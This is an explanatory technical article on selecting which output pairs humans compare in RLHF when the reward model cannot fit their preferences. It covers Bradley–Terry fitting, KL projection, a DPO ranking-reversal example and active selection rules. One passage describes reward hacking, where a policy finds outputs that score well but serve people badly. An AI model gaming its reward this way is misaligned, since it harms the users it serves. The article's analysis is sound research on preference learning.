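# Choosing which model outputs humans should compare when the reward model cannot fit their preferences

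## What is being selected, and what is a misspecified reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or a robot, on people's judgements of what it produces. Few people could write a formula for a good answer, but most can say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect comparisons, use them to fit a function that scores every output (the reward model), and train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. A computer can generate pairs of outputs far faster than developers can pay people to compare them, so researchers have proposed many rules for choosing which pairs to show people. Most of those rules assume that some setting of the reward model's parameters would reproduce people's choices exactly. When no setting does, the reward model is misspecified, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this.

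### One round of labelling

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts from a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. The developer takes a set of prompts and samples several outputs for each. With 1,000 prompts and four outputs for each, there are six pairs per prompt and 6,000 candidate pairs in total. These unlabelled pairs are the pool. If the developer can afford 500 human comparisons, that number is the label budget, and a selection rule picks 500 pairs from the pool. For each pair, an annotator reads the prompt and both outputs and marks the better one. The developer fits the reward model to these 500 comparisons and then trains the policy, the model that will produce outputs for users, to score highly on it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where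 it started. The new policy can generate outputs for another round.

A single query (a pair of outputs for one prompt, sent to a human to compare) provides little information. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that positions change and the user should check a current source. The participant preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from that label whether the reason was the correct name, the caveat or the greater length. Training a reward model to distinguish these reasons takes many such labels.

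A developer can select prompts (for example, more medical questions and fewer poems), pairs (which two of the four outputs to compare) or annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun give a general form of the selection rule, which computes a number called the acquisition score for every candidate in the pool and picks the candidate with the highest score. Where annotators differ in reliability, the rule instead scores each combination of a comparison and an annotator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that a learner can also generate outputs solely to ask about them. Choosing prompts changes the topics in the labelled data, choosing pairs changes the contrasts within a topic, and choosing annotators changes whose preferences the reward model learns.

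### The Bradley–Terry model and the log loss

Getting from labels to scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(a beats b, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If output a has reward 2 and output b has reward 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a wins with probability σ(1), or about 73%. The log loss of a label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator picks a and 1.31 if the annotator picks b. If people choose a 73% of the time, the average loss is 0.58, and no other reward difference gives a lower one. A reward model with a difference of 3 would predict a 95% chance that a wins. Its loss would be only 0.05 when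 a wins but 3.05 when b wins, for an average of 0.86. Minimizing the average loss therefore requires correct probabilities, not just correct winners, and even a perfect reward model has a loss well above zero.

Adding 100 to both rewards, making them 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1, would not have changed the predictions. Because annotators compare outputs only within a prompt, the added constant can even differ between prompts. A reward class (the set of functions the chosen model can represent) may therefore reproduce the true choice probabilities without containing the true reward, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) states explicitly.

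The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If the developer freezes the other layers, the reward is a weighted sum of the network's internal features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). Fitting it then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the compared outputs' feature vectors. Much of the theory of selection concerns this linear case.

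### Realisability

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the true choice probability for a pair as the preference of the whole population, and each label as a random draw from that population. The target distribution describes the prompts and pairs on which the reward model has to be accurate, such as those that arise when real users send requests to the policy. The query distribution describes how often each kind of pair gets a label. Random selection draws pairs from the target distribution, so the two distributions match except for chance differences, while any other selection rule makes them differ by design.

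Realisability is the assumption that the reward class contains at least one function r for which σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) equals the true choice probability on every pair that can occur under either distribution. It concerns the reward class and the response model jointly. Theoretical work often assumes it from the start. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) assumes that a true parameter vector generates the labels through the logistic formula.

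*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for a reward model to fit people's preferences in the least restrictive case, where the score can be any function. Each output must have a positive strength such that the odds of one output beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If a beats b by three to one and b beats c by three to one, then a must beat c by nine to one, or 90% of the time. If annotators choose a over c only 75% of the time, no assignment of scores matches all three figures, even though all three are consistent with ranking a first, b second and c third.

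Pukdee and colleagues also prove what the fit converges to when the condition fails. Minimising the log loss picks the function with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions) between its choice probabilities and the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. The result is the best-in-class reward if the weights follow the target distribution, but may be a different function otherwise.

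### A reward class that is too small

The simplest way for realisability to fail is for the reward class to lack a feature, or a combination of features, that people respond to. For example, annotators may want long answers to essay questions and short answers to factual ones, while the reward model has a single weight for length. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, mentions people who favour intermediate difficulty and people whose liking for an attribute levels off. A weighted sum of the raw attributes cannot express either preference.

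*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) shows the effect under active querying in a simulated human–robot task. The selection rule favored comparisons near the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes. A linear reward model stopped improving with more than 10% of preferences still wrong, while a Gaussian process, a flexible model that does not fix the shape of the function in advance, kept improving. This shows that well-chosen queries do not make up for a model's inability to fit the reward. The simulated human's reward was nonlinear by construction, so the experiment does not measure how often linear models fail to fit real preferences.

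### A wrong account of how people answer

However rich the reward class is, the formula that links rewards to answers can still be wrong. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues describe work from 2017 that models people as following the logistic formula 90% of the time and answering at random otherwise. If annotators behave this way, even a vastly better output wins at most 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If A beats B and B beats C at those odds, plain Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C at 361 to 1, but the annotators' odds still cannot exceed 19 to 1.

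Ties are another case the basic model doesn't cover, since it allows only wins and losses. An annotator who finds two outputs equally good but must choose may click on the left one. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, does record ties, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) handles them with a weighted variant of the model. But as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes, preference datasets seldom let annotators declare indifference. People may also attend to only some of the differences between two options. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tries to account for this for robots by giving each feature its own weight in each query.

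People's answers also depend on how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared the account that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward it collects with the account that they judge it by how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Showing people one of these quantities while they chose shifted their preferences towards the corresponding account. A response model therefore partly describes the labelling interface, and it may not fit answers collected through a different one.

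A subtler error is choice set misspecification, a mismatch between the options a person chose from and the options the learner believes she chose from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. They sorted these mismatches into five classes and simulated each in small gridworlds, where a person demonstrates a route and the learner infers how much she minds crossing lava and taking extra steps. Regret in these simulations is the reward lost by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the inference from the correct set.

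| Class | Learner's assumed options, relative to the person's | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the typical mistake did no harm. Swapping the two option sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case, or the reverse, and flips the sign of the regret. The harm occurred in B3, where one case reached a regret of 24.7. In this class, the person may pick the better of two bad routes while every alternative the learner considers is shorter and crosses less lava. The learner then infers the opposite of the truth, that she wants long routes and plenty of lava.

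These demonstrations used toy worlds, and pairwise labelling avoids most of the problem because the options are the two outputs on the screen. But the formula still does not describe the choice of an annotator who stops reading the longer output halfway, or who compares both outputs with a third answer she had expected.

### No common reward

Sometimes no single reward can describe a group of annotators even though each of them is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank outputs a, b and c as a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Social choice theorists call this loop a Condorcet cycle, and no scores can produce it.

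Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can get every majority preference right if and only if there is no such cycle. They also show that, with three or more annotators whose rankings follow a standard random model, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. Real annotators' rankings do not follow that model, and developers usually compare only a handful of outputs per prompt, so the theorem is better read as a warning about long lists than as an estimate of how common cycles are. Bradley–Terry can also fail when there is no cycle, as it does for the chain of three-to-one victories above.

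When a language model supplies the labels instead of people, there is direct evidence that a single ranking can fail to fit them. In forced choices about whom to sacrifice, one model in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across all the models and datasets in the paper, the inconsistencies were larger than random noise around any single ranking could explain.

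### Noise, scarcity and exploitation

Misspecification is different from three problems that people often confuse it with. The first is label noise, which is not a sign of misspecification because the Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement between annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which pairs of labellers or researchers agreed about 73% of the time. If the better output won 84% of the time on every pair, two independent labels for the same pair would agree at that rate, and Bradley–Terry could be exactly right.

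Collecting more labels reduces the errors caused by too little data, but errors from misspecification eventually level off. The clearest example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons and so treats the policy itself as an implicit reward model. A policy with limited parameters can express only some rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO can then reverse the order of preferences even with infinitely many labels generated exactly by a Bradley–Terry model, so neither noise nor scarce data explains the reversal.

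Reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well but serve people badly, happens later, when the policy is optimised against the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun stress that it can happen even when the reward model fits its comparisons well, because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent among them. The errors a policy exploits can come from misspecification, but they can also come from having too few labels for the kinds of output the policy ends up producing. Experiments with an artificial judge help to separate misspecification from reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the human to label up to 300,000 pairs, then fits reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to those labels. Because the judge can score any output, the experimenters can measure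 how badly a small model fits the comparisons separately from what happens when outputs are optimised against it.

### Large neural reward models

A reward model with billions of parameters may still be unable to represent people's preferences (that is, realisability may fail), because it sees only the prompt and the output. A doctor and a schoolchild may type the same medical question and want different answers, and extra parameters cannot supply the missing context. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on context the learner cannot observe. If pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average probability of winning rather than by expected utility.

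A reward model can also have much less effective capacity than its size suggests. Selection methods that need a full probability distribution over rewards often use a linear reward on frozen features, so the model can only represent rewards that are linear in those features, however large the underlying network. Even a huge network can't represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) if it gives each output a single score.

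None of this shows that a given large reward model is misspecified enough to matter. That is an empirical question, and the evidence on scale is mixed. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On test sets with well-defined answers, the largest model kept improving with more data, while the smallest failed to generalise on any of them, which looks like a capacity limit that larger models can overcome. On subjective test sets, there was no clear trend at any size. The models may already have reached the lowest loss possible when annotators genuinely disagree, as the exact model did at 0.58 in the worked case. They may also lack context, or the annotators may have no common reward. The average loss is consistent with all three explanations.

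## Why does the choice of comparisons change the result only when the model is wrong?

With enough labels, the chance errors in a fitted reward model disappear. If the reward class can reproduce people's true choice probabilities, the fit recovers them no matter which pairs the annotators compared, as long as the comparisons link all the outputs. If it can't, some error remains, and the number of labels on each pair determines how that error is spread across the pairs.

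### What the fit minimises

Take one prompt with several outputs. Let w_ij be the share of all labels that go to the pair of outputs i and j, and let p_ij be the true probability that i beats j. A reward function r predicts that probability as q_ij(r) = σ(r_i − r_j). As the number of labels grows, the fraction of comparisons that i wins against j approaches p_ij, so the average log loss approaches

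L(r) = −Σ w_ij [p_ij ln q_ij(r) + (1 − p_ij) ln(1 − q_ij(r))].

For a choice between two outputs, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities is

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Adding and subtracting p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) inside each bracket gives

L(r) = Σ w_ij KL(p_ij‖q_ij(r)) + Σ w_ij H(p_ij), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

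H is the entropy of the annotators' choices. It measures how much they disagree and does not involve r, so no choice of reward function can reduce it. Fitting the reward model therefore means minimising the first sum, label frequency times KL divergence, which is the earlier result from Pukdee and colleagues. With many prompts, the sum runs over those too. In the earlier example of an overconfident reward model, the average loss of 0.86 was made up of 0.582 entropy and 0.273 divergence.

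The general result is much older than RLHF. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) showed that maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the log loss, converges to a well-defined limit even when the truth lies outside the model. White credited Berk and Huber with apparently being the first to study the question. Stanford lecture notes, *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), derive the limit as the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and call it the KL projection. We can picture the truth as a point, the reward class as a surface that misses it, and the fit as the nearest point on that surface, where which point is nearest depends partly on how often each comparison is labelled.

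White also warned that the standard statistical tests become invalid under misspecification. The Stanford notes derive a corrected standard error, but it still measures the estimate's likely distance from the projection, so a developer can have a very precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### When the class contains the truth

Suppose some r* in the class gives exactly the true probabilities. Every KL term is then zero at r*, so the weighted sum is zero for any label frequencies. No other function can do better, because the terms are never negative. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, makes the same argument for prediction problems in general, where the true parameter minimises the expected loss at each input and therefore under every distribution of inputs.

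Another function can do as well as r* only if it matches the true probability, and therefore the true reward difference, on every labelled pair. These differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so if annotators compare output 1 with 3 and output 2 with 3, the difference between 1 and 2 follows, even though nobody compared them. If the labelled pairs link all the outputs in this way, every reward is fixed up to an added constant. If nobody ever compares output 2 with anything, a model with a separate reward for each output can give it any score.

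Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with the point that covariate shift matters for learning parameters only when the model is misspecified. In preference learning, the input is a pair of outputs and the label is the winner, so choosing pairs with a selection rule is a deliberate covariate shift.

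A model can be wrong without the comparison frequencies affecting the result. If a reward model had entirely separate parameters for medical prompts and for poems, moving labels from one topic to the other would not change the limit for either topic, however badly the model fitted them. The frequencies matter when pairs share parameters but are best fitted by different values of them.

All of this describes the limit of unlimited labels. With a finite label budget, the choice of comparisons affects how fast even a correct model's estimate improves. For example, suppose three outputs have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, each with its own free parameter, and 1,000 labels are divided between pairs 1–3 and 2–3. By the usual large-sample formula, an even split estimates the difference between outputs 1 and 2 with a standard error of about 0.17. With 900 labels on pair 1–3 and 100 on pair 2–3, the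 standard error is about 0.32. Both splits converge to the right answer, but the uneven one needs roughly three and a half times as many labels to reach the same precision.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for the excess loss on the target distribution. With n labels and a correct model, this loss is of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S measures how precisely the labelled inputs determine the parameters and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters increase the loss on the target inputs. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, ignoring logarithms. When the model is correct, a good selection rule therefore only has to make the trace small. They add that in some misspecified cases ordinary maximum likelihood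 converges to the wrong function, while a version with importance weights does not.

### Three outputs and one parameter

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy's implicit reward for an output is β ln(π(output)/π₀(output)), where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy it started from, and β sets the penalty for moving away. In October 2025, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO is a weighted KL projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can express this way, with the number of labels on each pair as the weights. (The printed proof has the wrong sign on the entropy term, which does no harm because the term is constant.)

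Their main example, which is small enough to check by hand, has three outputs with true rewards (1, 2, 0). Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the outputs with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The base policy has θ = 0, so it picks each output a third of the time. Up to a constant, the rewards this policy can express are (α, −α, 0) with α = βθ.

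No value of α gets the whole ranking right. The true ranking is 2, 1, 3, but a positive α ranks the outputs 1, 3, 2 and a negative α ranks them 2, 3, 1. Fitting each pair separately also gives a different α each time. The true difference between outputs 1 and 3 is 1, which requires α = 1. The true difference between outputs 1 and 2 is −1, which requires 2α = −1, so α = −0.5. The true difference between outputs 2 and 3 is 2, which requires α = −2.

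When the labels cover several pairs, the fit is a compromise. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

2w₁₂(σ(2α) − 0.269) + w₁₃(σ(α) − 0.731) + w₂₃(σ(α) − 0.119) = 0.

The brackets are the predicted minus the true probabilities that output 1 beats output 2, that 1 beats 3, and that 3 beats 2. The factor of 2 is there because the difference between outputs 1 and 2 changes twice as fast as α. The left side rises with α, so each set of frequencies has exactly one solution.

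| Share of labels on pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | Fitted α | Predicted chance that 1 beats 2 (true value 27%) | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100%, 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 1, 3, 2 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.60 | 77% | 1, 3, 2 |
| One third each | −0.43 | 30% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 0, 50%, 50% | −0.30 | 35% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 100%, 0, 0 | −0.50 | 27% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 0, 0, 100% | −2.00 | 2% | 2, 3, 1 |

Training only on labels for pair 1–3 makes the model rank the best two outputs in the wrong order, even though the labels are all correct and the model predicts that pair perfectly. The model can raise output 1 above output 3 only by lowering output 2 by the same amount.

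The sign of α flips when α = 0 solves the equation, which requires 0.231w₁₃ = 0.462w₁₂ + 0.381w₂₃. If the other two pairs get equal numbers of labels, the flip occurs at w₁₃ ≈ 65%. Dividing those labels differently keeps the threshold between 62% and 67%. So a modest imbalance changes α but doesn't reverse the order of the best two outputs here.

Random draws from the base policy in this example give each of the three pairs a third of the labels, so α = −0.43. Pair 1–3 can dominate, and cause the reversal, only if the base policy is different or someone chooses the pairs. An adaptive selection rule can make pair 1–3 dominate because it keeps changing how often each pair is compared in response to earlier labels. A base policy that seldom produces the best output can do the same. If it produced outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 45%, 10% and 45%, then 69% of the pairs of distinct outputs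 would be 1–3, and the fit would give α ≈ 0.08. If that base policy is the target, the reversed reward is the best-in-class reward, so the reversal is not due to sampling bias.

If the class instead has a free reward for each output, the fit recovers (1, 2, 0) exactly in the limit under every allocation of labels that links the three outputs. For example, splitting the labels 5%, 90% and 5% across the three pairs gives the same result as splitting them 0%, 50% and 50%. Small size alone does not make the one-parameter class fail. If the true rewards were (1, −1, 0), which it can fit, each of the three pairs on its own would give α = 1.

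### Wrong answers from a flexible class

When the response model is wrong, the choice of comparisons can change the result even if the reward model can fit a separate reward for each output. Suppose the true rewards are still (1, 2, 0) and, as before, annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Comparing outputs 1 and 2 directly gives a fitted difference of −0.89 (the reward of output 1 minus that of output 2). Comparing each only with output 3 gives fitted differences of 0.89 and 1.68, which imply a difference of −0.79 between outputs 1 and 2. The two allocations therefore converge to different estimates as the data grows, although the gap here is small and both rank output 2 above output 1.

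Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, find a related problem even when annotators make no errors. They estimate the parameter of a distribution from pairs of samples and from preferences that depend on the same parameter. If the preferences are deterministic but the fit assumes logistic noise, the estimate may not converge to the true parameter. Their condition for recovering it is an average over the distribution of pairs, so whether it holds can depend on how the pairs are drawn. It holds for the Gaussian and Laplace distributions in their paper.

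### Models that are nearly right

Ge and colleagues argue that the correctly specified case is increasingly the relevant one, because modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. In the three-output example, suppose the true rewards are (1, −0.8, 0), just outside the class (α, −α, 0). Fitting each pair alone gives α = 0.9, 1 and 0.8, and every allocation of comparisons across the pairs gives a value between 0.8 and 1. How often each pair is compared therefore hardly matters if the model is nearly right on every pair.

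Ge and colleagues make only a general remark about expressive power, and don't measure on preference data whether large reward models are that close to the truth. Sugiyama and colleagues report the same suggestion, that a complex enough model solves the problem, but object that very complex models have huge variance, so in practice people choose a model of intermediate complexity. They also point out that cross-validation, the usual way of choosing, is biased under covariate shift because it tests each model on held-out data from the training distribution. In preference learning, a developer who validates on the pairs a selection rule picked has this problem. In the three-output example, held-out labels on pair 1–3 would show a perfect fit at α = 1.

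### A policy worse than the one it started from

The reversal carries over to the policy. The base policy has an average reward of (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. If all labels are on pair 1–3 and β = 1, DPO ends at θ = 1, where the policy produces outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%. Training has made output 2, the best one, rarer and left users worse off by lowering the average reward to 0.85.

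This happens even with clean, unlimited labels. Gopalan and colleagues also rule out poor optimisation, because the policy in their example exactly minimises the loss. Earlier work had argued that DPO needs a base policy that covers the possible outputs well. The base policy in this example gives every output a probability of one third, so good coverage is not sufficient.

The direction of the change in average reward is more worrying than its size. Any positive θ lowers the average in this example, but it can't fall much below 0.85. With β = 10, which keeps the policy closer to the base, it falls only to 0.97. The general analysis relies on β being large, so it applies best where the policy changes least. For large β, the analysis also gives the best policy in the class, which corresponds to α = −0.5. Labelling only pair 1–2 happens to produce this value, and equal labelling comes close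 at −0.43.

### Does a separate reward model avoid the problem?

Gopalan and colleagues contrast DPO with two-stage training, the standard pipeline with a separate reward model. They note that two-stage training would have raised the average reward for any policy class, provided the first stage learned the true reward accurately. Their fix for DPO, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to imitate that ideal two-stage solution.

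The contrast depends on the assumption that the reward model can represent the true rewards. A reward model that can score each output independently recovers (1, 2, 0) from any allocation of comparisons that links all the outputs, and optimising the one-parameter policy against it gives a negative θ, as it should. But suppose the separate reward model can express only (α, −α, 0). Labels on pair 1–3 then give it the rewards (1, −1, 0), and the policy that maximises those rewards minus the penalty has θ = 1/β, the same policy DPO finds. The first stage of two-stage training minimises the same weighted sum of KL divergences as DPO, but over a different class of reward functions.

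In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out the comparison in general, also with unlimited data. They measure a policy by its true average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
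| Policy class too small | Two-stage at least as good, sometimes better | Depends on the case; equal if both can express the same rewards |

The developer's choice of models determines which cell applies. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known system with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion, which suggests that the reward model is more likely to be too small. However, they argue that the policy has the harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy writes word by word and has to reflect, at each word, the rewards of all the ways the answer might continue. The policy is therefore more prone to misspecification when the two models are the same size.

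They tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and used another model from the same family to provide the true rewards. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they froze everything except its last block and output layer. Two-stage training did better with the weak policy and an exact reward, while DPO did better with the weak reward model and a full policy. When both were weakened, two-stage training did worse than DPO, and they attributed this to how weak the reward model was. The models were small, each experiment used only three random seeds, and the comparison used online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs for labelling as it trains.

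Online DPO changes the query distribution during training, which changes the projection. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and both are too limited, online DPO can outperform both two-stage training and ordinary DPO. The models are no larger in those cases, so the gain comes from comparing different pairs. They also prove that when the reward class is adequate but the policy class is too small, online DPO can do worse than two-stage training, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss track the true objective.

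## How do selection rules decide which outputs to label?

A selection rule deliberately changes which pairs people compare, whereas online DPO changes them as a side effect of training the policy. Developers using a selection rule usually rescore the pool each time they refit the reward model. Some rules select the pairs from which the reward model would learn the most, while others select the pairs most useful for training the policy, and the two kinds can select completely different pairs from the same pool.

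As a running example, take three pairs of outputs, P, Q and R, each for a different prompt. Three reward models, trained on the same labels from different random starting points, each predict a reward gap for every pair (the first output's reward minus the second's). They predict 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for P; 2, 0 and −2 for Q; and 3, 3.2 and 2.8 for R.

### Smallest predicted gap

Uncertainty sampling, the rule that requires the least computation, picks the pair with the smallest |r(x, a) − r(x, b)|, which is the pair whose predicted win probability is closest to 50%. For the earlier pool of 6,000 pairs, the reward model has to score 4,000 outputs, and each gap then takes one subtraction.

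Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, turn this into a threshold rule for DPO, which they call ADPO. If the predicted gap is below 1.5, meaning that the model gives the likelier winner less than an 82% chance, a human labels the pair. Otherwise the model supplies the label and trains on its own prediction. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and the results, in which a higher threshold leads to more queries, make the intention clear.)

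Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish pairs that all the models predict are close from pairs on which the models disagree, because it uses only the average predicted gap. That average is zero for both P and Q. All three models predict a near tie for P, so its label will be nearly random whichever model is right. For Q, one model gives the first output an 88% chance of winning and another gives it 12%, so a label would be evidence against one of them.

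### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of their predicted gaps:

s(x, a, b) = SD over k of [r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)], where r_k is the k-th model.

The ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the labels so far. Training several full-sized reward models would take a lot of compute, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) attaches several small networks, or heads, to one frozen language model. The language model processes each output once, and each head turns the result into a reward with little extra computation.

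Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how outputs compare, so the heads' rewards could drift apart by constants and show disagreement where there is none. Melikidze and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that keeps the rewards in each labelled pair centred on zero. They add a second penalty, which fades as labelling proceeds, to keep each head close to its own random starting values. Without it, all the heads might settle on the same function and the disagreement would vanish.

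### Expected information gain

Disagreement about a reward gap is useful only if it leads to different predictions about the label. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) measures this directly. Let p_k be model k's predicted probability that the first output wins, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. Then

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k),

where H is the entropy from before, now with base-2 logarithms so that the answer is in bits. H(p̄) is the total uncertainty about the label. The average of H(p_k) is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right.

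For Q, the average probability is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The three models' own entropies are 0.53, 1 and 0.53 bits, which average 0.68, so a label is expected to provide about 0.32 bits of information. For P, the entropy of the average probability is also 1 bit, but the models' own entropies average 0.999 bits, so a label is expected to provide almost no information.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, also use information gain to choose pairs of robot trajectories, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They start with a probability distribution over weight vectors of length at most one. After each answer, they use Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each weight vector by the probability of that answer under those weights. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so they draw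 samples from it with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits plausible weights more often. To speed up sampling, they replace the logistic formula with one that treats every weight vector consistent with the answer as equally good, whatever margin it predicts. They then search for the pair with the highest information gain.

The method has to repeat the sampling and the search for every query while the person waits. Biyik and colleagues mention that participants in an earlier study of a similar system complained about its speed. Each query also depends on the previous answer, so annotators can't work in parallel.

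### Optimal experimental design

If the reward is linear in known features, a formula can replace the samples. Write z for the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs in a pair, so that the reward gap is θᵀz for a parameter vector θ. The Fisher information matrix adds up what the labelled pairs reveal about θ:

F = Σ σ′(θᵀz) z zᵀ, where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)).

The slope σ′ is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so a tie carries more than five times the weight of a gap of 3 when the features are the same. The inverse F⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated θ, and zᵀF⁻¹z approximates the variance of the predicted gap for pair z. Both use a Gaussian approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

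A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of F, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible θ. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀF⁻¹z over the pool. A rule that picks one pair at a time can use the increase in the logarithm of the determinant from labelling z once:

ln det(F + σ′(θᵀz) z zᵀ) − ln det F = ln(1 + σ′(θᵀz) zᵀF⁻¹z).

With 4,096 features, F has about 17 million entries. Scoring 6,000 pairs takes roughly 100 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. F depends on the unknown θ, so an adaptive rule computes F from the current estimate of θ and recomputes it after each round of labels.

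*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dependence by leaving out σ′. Before any labelling starts, its method runs an iterative optimiser on the feature differences of all candidate pairs to find what share of the label budget each pair should get. It then sends the pairs out in those proportions. Leaving out σ′ does little harm under the paper's assumptions, because all feature vectors and θ are restricted to length one. No reward gap can then exceed 2, so σ′ varies only between 0.105 and 0.25.

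*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* objects that D- and G-optimal designs consider only how wide the confidence interval for each gap is, and ignore where it lies. If the interval runs from 2 to 6, we already know who wins, however wide it is. The greedy rule proposed there instead scores a pair by its remaining uncertainty,

D(z) − |θ̂ᵀz|,

where D(z) is the half-width of the confidence interval and θ̂ the current estimate. The score is positive only while the interval includes zero. So the rule seeks near-ties, but only those the model is still unsure about.

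### Rules from dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out which one wins. The learner usually wants to find good options while showing few bad ones, so selection rules for this problem combine an estimate of quality with a bonus for uncertainty. An upper confidence bound is the highest plausible reward for an output given the labels so far. Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each output from the plausible range and acts as if the draws were correct.

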